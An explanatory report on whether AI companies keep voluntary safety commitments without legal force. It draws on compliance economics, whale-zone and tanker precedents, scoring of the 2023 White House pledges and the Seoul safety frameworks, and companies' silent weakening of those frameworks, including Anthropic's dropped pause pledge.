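# Whether voluntary AI safety standards are followed without legal force

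## What counts as a voluntary standard and what counts as following it

A voluntary standard is a published rule or specification that no law requires anyone to follow. Such standards exist for nuts and bolts, chemical plants and the internet, and AI companies have signed or written many in the past few years. Whether firms follow the standards they sign is an old question in other industries, but it matters more than usual in AI because there is little binding law. Many AI companies have published voluntary safety frameworks, but only a few jurisdictions have begun to make risk management a formal requirement, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a news summary of an international scientific review.

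AI companies are still making new pledges. In September 2026, Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls. ("Frontier" AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.) Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, mostly welcomed it as a path toward self-regulation. But in July 2026, a third-party review had found that the leading companies had retreated from some of their safety protocols, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

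### Standards, regulations and promises

The usual definitions come from trade law. Annex 1 of the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, which limits how far members may use product rules to obstruct imports, distinguishes technical regulations from standards. A technical regulation sets out the characteristics of a product or how it is made, and "compliance is mandatory". A standard is a document that a recognised body has approved for common and repeated use, with rules, guidelines or characteristics for products or production methods, and "compliance is not mandatory". The two could have identical text, but a seller may lawfully sell a product that fails a standard, at the risk of losing buyers, and may not sell one that fails a technical regulation. China makes the same distinction by labelling mandatory standards GB and recommended ones GB/T.

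According to an explanatory note in the annex, the trade treaty uses "standard" only for voluntary documents, while the vocabulary of the international standards bodies allows a standard to be either mandatory or voluntary.

The treaty definition fits AI badly in two ways. It leaves out services, and many customers use AI models as an online service. It also requires a recognised body, and an AI company writing its own safety policy is not one. So the wider meaning is more useful for AI. It covers any published rule or specification that no law requires anyone to follow, whoever wrote it.

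Documents of this wider sort range from vague to exact. The vaguer ones include promises such as the Dumfries House Principles of December 2026, ten principles for "responsible development" of AI. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. A code of conduct is more exact because it names practices. A safety framework is a frontier AI company's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. It is also more exact than a promise, at least where the company writes it as a set of conditions of the form "if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place". A technical standard is the most exact, since it specifies what to test, which method to use and which result is a pass. The more exact a document is, the easier it is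 for an outsider to recognise a breach.

A rule's precision is separate from its legal force. *The Concept of Legalization*, by Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, divides the legal character of international rules into obligation, precision and delegation (giving third parties authority to interpret and apply the rules). A voluntary standard can be more precise than a law. For example, a speed limit of ten knots is equally precise whether a coast guard orders it or requests it.

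### Adoption, conformity and effect

Suppose a firm signs a standard that consists of ten safety tests. It runs five of them, and it would have run those five anyway.

The firm has adopted the standard, meaning that it claims to follow it by signing, certifying or publishing a policy. Its conformity, meaning how far it does what the standard says, is one half, or zero if only the full set of ten tests counts. Effect is the change in safety or behaviour that would not have happened without the standard, and here it is zero because the firm would have behaved the same way anyway. On a list of signatories, the firm would still count as a success. A standard can also have an effect without adoption, as when a firm never signs but runs all ten tests because its customers have started to ask for the results.

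Adoption is easier to count than conformity, which has to be checked by sampling, testing or inspection. This is called self-attestation when the firm checks itself and reports the result, and third-party assessment when an independent body does the checking. Frontier AI companies still rely mostly on self-attestation. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), they define what safety means, judge whether they have met their own standard and interpret the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that outside assessments of whether developers keep to their frameworks remain limited, with no standardised external audits and little public information.

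Effect is the hardest to measure, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the standard. Researchers have come close to this in only a few places, including the sea off the US east coast. Since December 2008, a federal rule has required ships of 65 feet or more to travel at ten knots or less in certain zones during certain months, to avoid killing North Atlantic right whales. The rule is law, not a voluntary standard, but the same zones have no limit for the rest of the year, so researchers can compare how ships behave with and without it. *Compliance with vessel speed restrictions to protect North Atlantic right whales* (Silber, Adams and Fonnesbeck, 2014) tracked 201,862 trips by 8,009 vessels, using the position signals that ships broadcast.

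In the first season, ships stayed within the ten-knot limit for the whole trip on 4.0% of trips, compared with 1.7% out of season, when there was no limit. On this measure, the law had an effect of only about two percentage points. But ships covered 57.3% of their distance above ten knots when the limit applied and 83.4% when it did not, a difference of 26 points. Many captains had slowed down without fully obeying, so the rule's apparent effect depends on which measure is used. The *North Atlantic Right Whale (Eubalaena glacialis) Vessel Speed Rule Assessment* also found that speeds fell over the years even when the limits were off, so the rule may have affected the out-of-season speeds used for comparison.

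Slowing ships is also only a means of protecting whales. The Marine Mammal Commission (2026), a US government agency, counts ten right whale deaths from ship strikes in the decade before the rule and four in the decade after. Recorded injuries rose over the same period, perhaps partly because observers were looking harder. With numbers this small, nobody can be sure how much of the drop in deaths the rule caused.

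### Why some standards enforce themselves

Some voluntary standards need no inspectors, because firms lose by abandoning them. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, treat the choice of a standard that makes products work together as a game between two firms, each with a favourite design. As an illustration, suppose each firm earns 4 if they use different designs and 10 if they use the same one, and the firm whose favourite is chosen earns an extra 2. The other firm still earns 10 by using its rival's design and only 4 by going back to its own, so it stays. Similarly, a bolt maker who abandons the common thread loses business because his bolts no longer fit anyone else's nuts. Firms may fight bitterly over which standard to choose, especially when the extra payoff is large, but once the choice is settled, both earn more by keeping to it.

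A costly safety standard has different payoffs from a coordination standard. Suppose each of two AI companies can run tests that cost it 3 and are worth 2 to each company because they prevent accidents that would damage the whole industry. If both test, each gains 1. If only one tests, it loses 1 and its rival gains 2. If neither tests, neither gains anything. Each company is therefore better off by 1 if it skips the tests, whatever its rival does. This is a Prisoners' Dilemma, and *International "Standards" and International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) makes the contrast between it and coordination one of the two key distinctions in its typology of standards.

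*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes much the same problem in AI safety. A laboratory that alone lets hostile outsiders try to replicate its safety claims pays for the extra work and risks falling behind other laboratories in funding, hiring and market position. This looks closer to a Prisoners' Dilemma than to a coordination failure, as the paper calls it, because a laboratory could still gain by skipping the work after its rivals had agreed to do it. Farrell and Simcoe observe that firms with common goals can solve a coordination problem by holding a meeting. A meeting or signing ceremony does much less to solve a Prisoners' Dilemma.

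The whale zones mostly support this. Besides the mandatory zones, the US government announces temporary voluntary ones, where it only asks ships to slow down. The Marine Mammal Commission puts compliance in the mandatory zones at 81% in the 2018–19 season. That figure may use a different measure from the 4.0% above, so the two do not show a trend. In the voluntary zones, only a small portion of vessels slowed down.

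A voluntary ten-knot zone in the St. Lawrence Estuary in Quebec changed ships' behaviour. Ships there complied about as well as earlier research had reported for mandatory US zones with the same limit, according to *A voluntary conservation agreement reduces the risks of lethal collisions*. Two federal departments co-chaired the group that drew up the measures, and the government paid to monitor the ships. Compliance with the speed limit then levelled off, and compliance with a neighbouring no-go area stayed low. A costly voluntary standard can evidently work when compliance is monitored, at least for a while and for its less costly requirements.

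### The firm's choice as a formula

A simple inequality ties these cases together. A firm conforms when

c < p × L + b

Here c is the cost of conforming, p is the chance that someone catches the firm if it does not conform, L is what the firm loses if caught, and b is any private benefit of conforming, such as a better product or fewer accidents. With a voluntary standard, L consists of losses such as lost customers, bad press and a weaker position in a lawsuit, but no fine for the breach itself.

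Take a testing standard that costs a firm $1 million a year and brings it $200,000 in private benefit.

| Case | Chance of being caught (p) | Loss if caught (L) | p × L + b | Does the firm conform? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | $4 million | $0.4 million | No |
| Penalty five times larger | 5% | $20 million | $1.2 million | Yes |
| Detection five times likelier | 25% | $4 million | $1.2 million | Yes |
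| Large penalty, no detection | 0% | $20 million | $0.2 million | No |

In theory, a fivefold rise in the penalty deters violations as much as a fivefold rise in the probability of detection, p. But no penalty is large enough if p is zero, and p is roughly zero for a promise that no outsider can check.

Compliance can depend heavily on how easy violations are to detect, as the rules for oil tankers show. MARPOL, the international treaty on pollution from ships, limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea and also required them to install equipment, including ballast tanks kept separate from the cargo. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, puts the cost of the separate tanks at $5 million a ship plus $1,500 a voyage, while careful operation within the discharge limits could save $17,000 a voyage in oil. Yet Mitchell (1994),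 in *Regime design matters*, found much higher compliance with the equipment rule. An inspector in any port could see whether a ship had the tanks, and the port state could detain it if it did not. A government often needed an aircraft or a patrol ship in the right place to catch an illegal discharge.

The $17,000 saving should have encouraged compliance with the discharge limits, but apparently it was not enough. A likely reason is that the oil often belonged to the oil companies, while independent owners ran the tankers. A benefit counts toward b only if it reaches whoever decides whether to comply.

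The inequality also implies that a standard changes a firm's behaviour only when c is between b and p × L + b, which is $200,000 to $400,000 at the starting point in the table. Below that range, the firm would have done the work without the standard, and above it, the firm ignores the standard. The firm that ran five tests out of ten may have run only the five whose benefits to it exceeded their cost.

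Real firms do not calculate this neatly. Silber and colleagues counted 28 penalty notices for speeding in the whale zones, with an average fine of $21,845. Spread over all 8,009 vessels, that is about $76 each, which gives an owner little financial reason to slow a cargo ship. Yet the share of fully compliant trips rose from 4.2% in the season before the first fines to 23.7% by the fifth season. Shipowners may have overestimated the chance of a fine or disliked seeing their company named in a press release.

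Among the fined vessels, full compliance rose from 3.3% of trips to 40.4%, but officials had picked out flagrant offenders, and only 14 of the 28 vessels made any later trips through the zones. Among members of a large shipping association who only received monthly lists of their own ships' speeds, it rose from 3.3% to 29.0%. The programmes overlapped, so the study could not separate their effects. Detection seems to have some effect even without a penalty. Marine Mammal Commission figures show that in a later pilot project, automatic radio messages led 63% of speeding ships to slow down.

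For frontier AI, c can be very high and p is low. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an argument by the AI governance researcher Schuett that the high cost of pausing development gives companies a strong incentive to comply only superficially. Several current proposals aim to raise p. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry body that would test advanced models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes accredited outside auditors.

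### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

A standard is de facto binding when no law requires it but ignoring it has serious consequences, because a buyer, court, regulator or insurer relies on it. A standard can become de facto binding in five main ways, each of which raises p, L or b.

- **Purchasing:** a large customer, often a government, buys only from firms that conform, as *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends for public procurement of AI.
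- **Liability:** a court takes the standard as evidence of what a careful firm would have done, or a legislature creates a statutory defence, which protects a firm from some or all liability if it followed a named standard.
- **Market entry:** retailers, platforms or certifiers turn away products that do not conform, although the law would allow their sale.
- **Informal government pressure:** officials let a firm understand that contracts, permits or goodwill depend on its cooperation.
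- **Reference in law:** a statute or regulation names the standard as a way to meet a legal duty, or copies its content into a mandatory rule, and the WTO agreement encourages such borrowing by obliging members to base technical regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate.

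## The 2023 promises of AI companies to the White House

In July 2023, the Biden administration secured eight voluntary commitments on AI from seven companies. The companies faced no penalty for breaking the commitments, and nobody had the job of checking compliance, so the commitments are a fair test of what voluntary promises achieve without enforcement.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists all eight commitments. The companies promised to have staff and outside experts attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. They promised to guard their unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, and to publish reports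 on what each significant new model can and cannot do. The last two commitments were to prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy, and to use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The first seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them in September 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple signed in July 2024. In the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), officials welcomed Apple and called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation", but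 did not say whether the first 15 companies had kept them.

The wording changed between the first two rounds. In July, commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than the industry frontier, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company whose new model trailed its rivals' could argue that it had promised nothing about that model. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best. It also added qualifiers, such as requiring red-teamers to consider dangers like weapons development and self-replication only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Both versions were to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

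### From eight promises to 480 scores

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, made the first comprehensive attempt to score the signatories. They began by cutting the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the official wording. The commitment on model weights, for instance, became three:

- Does the company store and work with the weights in a secure environment?
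- Does it have a programme to detect threats from insiders?
- Does it limit access to people whose jobs require it?

Google got one point out of three. It had said publicly that it restricts access to staff with a business need, but the researchers found nothing on the other two points for its Gemini models.

Next they collected documents the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as technical reports, policies and blog posts, and used an AI search tool to find more. They left out leaks, press reports and outside analyses. When an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

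Two of the researchers then independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. A pair got a 1 only if public documents showed that the company had done what the indicator required. The two agreed on 363 pairs, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. That agreement is well above the roughly 50% expected if both had assigned 1s at random at the rate found in the final scores, but a second team could well have reached different answers on many pairs.

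### What the scores were

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues give the average as 52% on the conference website, 54% in the proceedings and 53% in the latest preprint, where the individual scores add up to 256 out of 480 points.

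The preprint's scores by commitment vary widely:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 6 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 0 |
| Model weight security | 3 | 23% | 10 |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% | 8 |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 0 |
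| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 5 |

In the paper's abstract, the average score for model weight security is 17%, with eleven companies at zero. The average in the score sheet is 23% because Palantir gets full marks by default, as the researchers did not know it to be a frontier developer. Scoring Palantir at zero lowers the average to 17%. Weight security is the weakest commitment at either figure.

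Default points also inflate the 92% score for marking content. Eight companies did not make audio or image models, and each got four points by default. Without those 32 points and Palantir's three, the overall average falls to just under 50%.

Early signatories scored higher, with the July 2023 group averaging 69% and the September group 45%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for everyone else. These two comparisons largely overlap, because the Forum's six members are also six of the seven July signatories. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average. Signing early therefore seems to matter less than being the kind of company that belongs to the Forum.

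Companies also earned points for sharing information just by being members, but at most two out of 30. That would explain about 7 of the gap's 34 percentage points. The rest could reflect better conduct or more staff to write technical reports.

### What a zero means

A company could score zero and still have kept its promise, because a zero means only that the scorers found no public document proving it had. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones, yet scored zero out of three on red-teaming because it had not published enough about which risks they covered or how they worked. Stability AI and Scale AI each got a point for taking part in the same red-teaming challenge.

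Companies had mostly not promised to publish such evidence. Wang and colleagues name public reporting as the only exception, but the red-teaming commitment also includes a promise to disclose procedures. These two commitments account for ten of the 30 indicators, and companies averaged 56% on them. They averaged 42% on the rest, excluding the four on marking content. Some of the zeros in that second group are probably cases where a company acted but didn't publish evidence of it. But 56% is a poor result on matters that companies had said they would make public.

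In places the scoring was stricter than the promise. Companies could meet the commitment on reporting flaws by setting up new bounties, contests or prizes, or by adding their AI systems to an existing "bug bounty" programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. The researchers scored these alternatives as two separate indicators, so Google got 50% for extending its existing programme, although the wording allows this. If either route had been enough, eight of the 16 companies would have passed and the average would have been 50%, not 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for red-teaming every listed danger, although the September signatories had promised to look at those dangers only where relevant.

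A score of 1 is also weak in one respect, because it rests on self-attestation. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a review one year after the first signing, reported that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI a point for including them, based on a company page from 2023. The programme may have changed in late 2024, or one of the two readings may be wrong.

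Google, Microsoft and Meta all earned the point for including AI systems in their bounty programmes, even though the programmes left out important safety problems such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Transformer also cited a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of the model GPT-4o in a single week. OpenAI has full marks for red-teaming, based largely on its published account of a later model, o1. Yes-or-no scores cannot distinguish a thorough programme from a token one, and a company's own documents are weak evidence of which it has.

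Even perfect scores for conformity would not show whether the promises changed what companies did. The study does not compare the signatories with companies such as Elon Musk's xAI, which never publicly appeared among them, or with their own conduct before July 2023. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they had good commercial reasons to do so anyway. Salesforce earned its point for protecting children through its role in a task force, and the evidence for that role dates from 2019, four years before Salesforce signed.

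FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* suggests that the pledges at least made companies more open, since Google and Salesforce published updates on their progress. It also says companies were probably already working on many of the promised areas. Scoring xAI on the same 30 indicators, or rescoring the signatories on documents from before July 2023, would give a rough estimate of the pledges' effect.

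### The researchers' reply and recommendations

Wang and colleagues defend judging the companies on what they publish, because the companies made these promises in public and have spoken in favour of transparency. Relying on company documents also lets each company control its own score. Some secrecy about security is reasonable, but for each of the three indicators on model weights, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably disclose more without helping anyone steal the weights. These are good reasons to grade companies on openness, but a missing document does not prove that a company broke its promise.

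Because they had difficulty with scoring, they recommend that each commitment state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. "Protecting children", for example, could mean blocking abusive images or limiting how young children use chatbots. Meta got the point for this commitment by working with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

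They also want commitments to fit each company's business, since a firm that doesn't develop models has few weights to guard. A later set of White House commitments, on sexual images made without consent, did this by giving Meta and Microsoft different duties.

The third recommendation is public verification. The White House had no system for monitoring the companies or informing the public. Wang and colleagues suggest, for example, that six months after signing, companies publish a report explaining what they did for each commitment and whether the promise changed their behaviour. Such reports would make breaches easier to detect and provide some evidence of the commitments' effect, though that evidence would still come from the companies themselves.

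### After the change of administration

President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset*, 2025). The order had required leading AI companies to share safety test results with the government. The rescission did not cancel the companies' voluntary commitments, which were separate from the order.

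Between the election and the inauguration, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep the commitments. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce replied with general statements about cooperation or responsible AI, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. None of the three companies that reaffirmed the pledge scored above 50% in the study, and the two that declined to comment were among the top four. This may be chance with so few companies, but whether a company reaffirmed the pledge was evidently a poor guide to how well it documented its compliance.

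Nobody appears to have repeated the full scoring with evidence from after 2024, so later conduct is known only from individual cases. In March 2025, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had removed the commitments from its website. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark replied that the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). A page that Anthropic updated in July 2026 gives the company's own account of how it is meeting its voluntary commitments, grouped by theme because the frameworks it has joined overlap. Wang and colleagues had praised an earlier Anthropic page of this kind, which matched each commitment to the company's actions.

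Google, which had scored 86% on public reporting in the study, was a more contentious case. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported in April 2025 that the company had released its newest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, without a safety report, in apparent violation of its promises to the US government and at international summits. Google published a short document three weeks after making the model available as a "preview". It told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate", and that a fuller technical report would come with the final version. The 2023 text requires a report for every significant new public release within its scope, but it sets no deadline and doesn't say whether a preview counts as a release, so outsiders could see immediately that the report was missing but couldn't prove a breach.

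## The safety frameworks promised at the Seoul summit

In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, which the British and South Korean governments hosted. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI signed, as did developers from France, Canada, China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The companies restated all eight White House promises as "current best practices" and added a new promise that each would publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

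### What the companies promised

Each company that signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (archived by AGORA, 2024) promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", and to explain how it had chosen them. It would also describe its safeguards for keeping risks below those thresholds and what it would do if a model reached one. It could continue development and deployment only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard could achieve that, the company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

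Suppose a company sets a threshold at models that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and tests show that its new model can do this. The company may still release the model if filters reliably block such help. Otherwise, it has to hold the model back.

The promise contains no exception for a company whose rivals are moving forward. It does allow companies' approaches to "evolve in the future", as long as they publish updates with their reasons, but it is unclear how much they may change. On a narrow reading, a company may change its tests and safeguards but not the rule against deploying a model above the threshold. On a broad reading, it may change that rule too, since the clause covers every numbered paragraph of the text, including the one that contains the rule.

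### Who published a framework

Four more companies signed later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The UK government last added names to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page on 7 February 2025, days before the French summit. A copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* from March 2025, just after the deadline, lists the companies that had published policies by then.

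| Position | Original 16 signatories | Four later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Framework published by March 2025 | 9 | 2 (Magic, Nvidia) |
| Draft by March 2025, final version in August | 1 (xAI) | 0 |
| A related document, but no framework for severe risks | 2 (IBM, Samsung) | 0 |
| Nothing | 4 (Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu) | 2 (01.AI, Minimax) |

Within about a month of the deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had published at least a draft. But the Midas Project (2025) said in a release of 19 February that most of the original signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not met every part of the promise. Meta did publish a framework, so counting documents suggests higher compliance than checking their contents.

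The number of developers with safety frameworks has not risen since. In December 2025, METR listed the same six companies as having none, and a September 2026 study still found only 12 developers with frameworks. Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) are among the companies without one.

The Seoul promise seems to explain only some of these frameworks. Anthropic had published its framework in September 2023, and Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within a few months, so these three evidently didn't need the summit. Of the other nine, Magic and Naver published in 2024, months before the deadline, and seven published around it. Apparently no company has published a first framework in the year and a half since, and those that ignored the deadline have felt little pressure to catch up. The timing suggests that the deadline prompted several companies to publish,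 although new laws that refer to such frameworks may also have influenced them.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), working at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under that model, a company looks for risks, including unfamiliar ones, and decides how much risk it will accept. It then chooses measurable warning signs, ties each to a required level of protection, and settles who makes the decisions and who checks them.

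Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best score any company achieved on each criterion would get 54% overall, which the researchers call the peer ceiling.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every peer's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
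| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The 54% figure weakens the excuse that better commitments are impractical, since at least one competitor has already put each of them in writing. It doesn't prove that one company could manage them all at once. The gap is widest for governance, perhaps because companies can copy governance arrangements from other industries, but nobody yet knows how to do some of the risk analysis.

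Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, so an outsider can't tell whether a model has breached the threshold. This falls short of the Seoul promise, which included a statement that it should be possible to assess this.

Other low scores concern things the companies never clearly promised. Seven of the 12 got zero for internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on a fixed list of risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Most used noncommittal phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions such as pausing development.

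Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, since their benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice. They scored whether a commitment appears in a company's document, without judging its quality or checking whether the company carries it out. A company with careful engineers but few written commitments would therefore score badly.

### How companies changed their frameworks

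A company can rewrite its own framework at any time, so a score for one version may soon be out of date. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions from the seven companies that had published more than one. For each commitment in the older version, Zhu recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it in the newer one. The comparison covered 710 commitments, including those that appeared only in the newer versions.

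A change counted as material if it altered how the commitment binds the company, for example by raising a threshold, dropping an outside evaluator or turning "will" into "may". Zhu then read the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, and sorted the material changes into three groups. A change was announced if a reader of the account would learn that this commitment, or a class of commitments including it, had moved in this direction. It was partially announced if the account mentioned the subject but not the direction or substance, and silent if the account did not identify it at all. The silent revision rate has two forms:

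strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Microsoft's 2026 revision, a conveniently small example, contained 21 material changes. Microsoft announced 3, partially announced 5 and did not mention 13. The strict rate, which counts partial announcements as silent, is (13 + 5) / 21, or 86%, and the lenient rate is 13 / 21, or 62%. One partially announced change affected reviews of the framework itself. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements every six months, and the revision changed this to at least every twelve. In the changelog, Microsoft mentioned only "adjusting the update cadence", so readers could not tell from it that reviews could become half as frequent.

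Eight of the 12 pairs came with a company account, and together they contained 392 material changes. The rate of silent changes was 64% on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so they are left out of the average and don't raise it. The average also leaves out five Anthropic revisions that came with a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit. Zhu counts these as fully disclosed but examined only one of them closely. Its redline showed all five material changes, two of which would otherwise have been silent on the strict reading.

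Of the 306 changes to existing commitments across all 12 pairs, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one threshold as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Although the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, the next version refers only to "historical rates", without the number.

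The 75% figure covers only the weakening and strengthening of existing commitments, and leaves out 173 new ones. If the new ones also count as changes, weakenings make up about 48% of the total. A new commitment does not necessarily make up for a lost one, and 57 of the new ones came from a single rewrite by Meta. Still, the companies were adding to parts of their frameworks while weakening others.

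Companies were also less open about weakenings than about strengthenings, at least on the strict reading, where 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent. On the lenient reading the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. So companies mentioned the subject of a weakening about as often as that of a strengthening, but were vaguer about how it had changed. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. The people who write changelogs may be keener to describe what they have added.

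These numbers depend heavily on judgement, mostly by language models. Claude, a model made by Anthropic, one of the companies under study, did the first round of coding. Zhu individually reviewed 244 of the 710 entries, spot-checked 45 of the rest and later re-examined 249 that had been coded differently in repeat runs. The second coders were other Claude models, so no human apart from Zhu coded entries independently. Their agreement with the final codes on whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

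The lenient rate is the least certain result. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64% and the share of weakenings from 77% to 75%. The strict rate also depends on the unit of counting, and drops to 49% if a whole section of a framework counts as one unit. There is no comparable study of standards in another industry, so nobody knows whether 64% is unusual.

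### The retreat from pledges to pause

Companies loosened some of their commitments, including the most demanding one, which was to stop developing or deploying a model if they could not keep its risks within set limits. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of it between September 2023 and July 2026.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay deployment whenever its ability to build more powerful models exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. The second version, in October 2024, replaced that passage with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if the required safeguards were not ready. Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's account of the revision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling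 Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and still included a promise to pause training in some circumstances.

Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped the general pledge, this time openly. The main changes were as follows:

| Matter | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
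| Pausing when safeguards are inadequate | Implied by the policy as a whole | Delay only in certain cases, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead over its rivals |
| Security strong enough to stop theft of model weights by hostile states | The company's own commitment at a future capability level | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | Commitment | Commitment |
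| Report on the overall risk from its models | No regular report | Every three to six months |

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the thresholds had not prompted the government action Anthropic had hoped for. Third, one company might be unable to meet the higher safety requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged its own top level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

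Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), describes the difficulty as a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic still recommends strict safeguards for the industry but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company changed its rule before the rule had required it to stop, and it says the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

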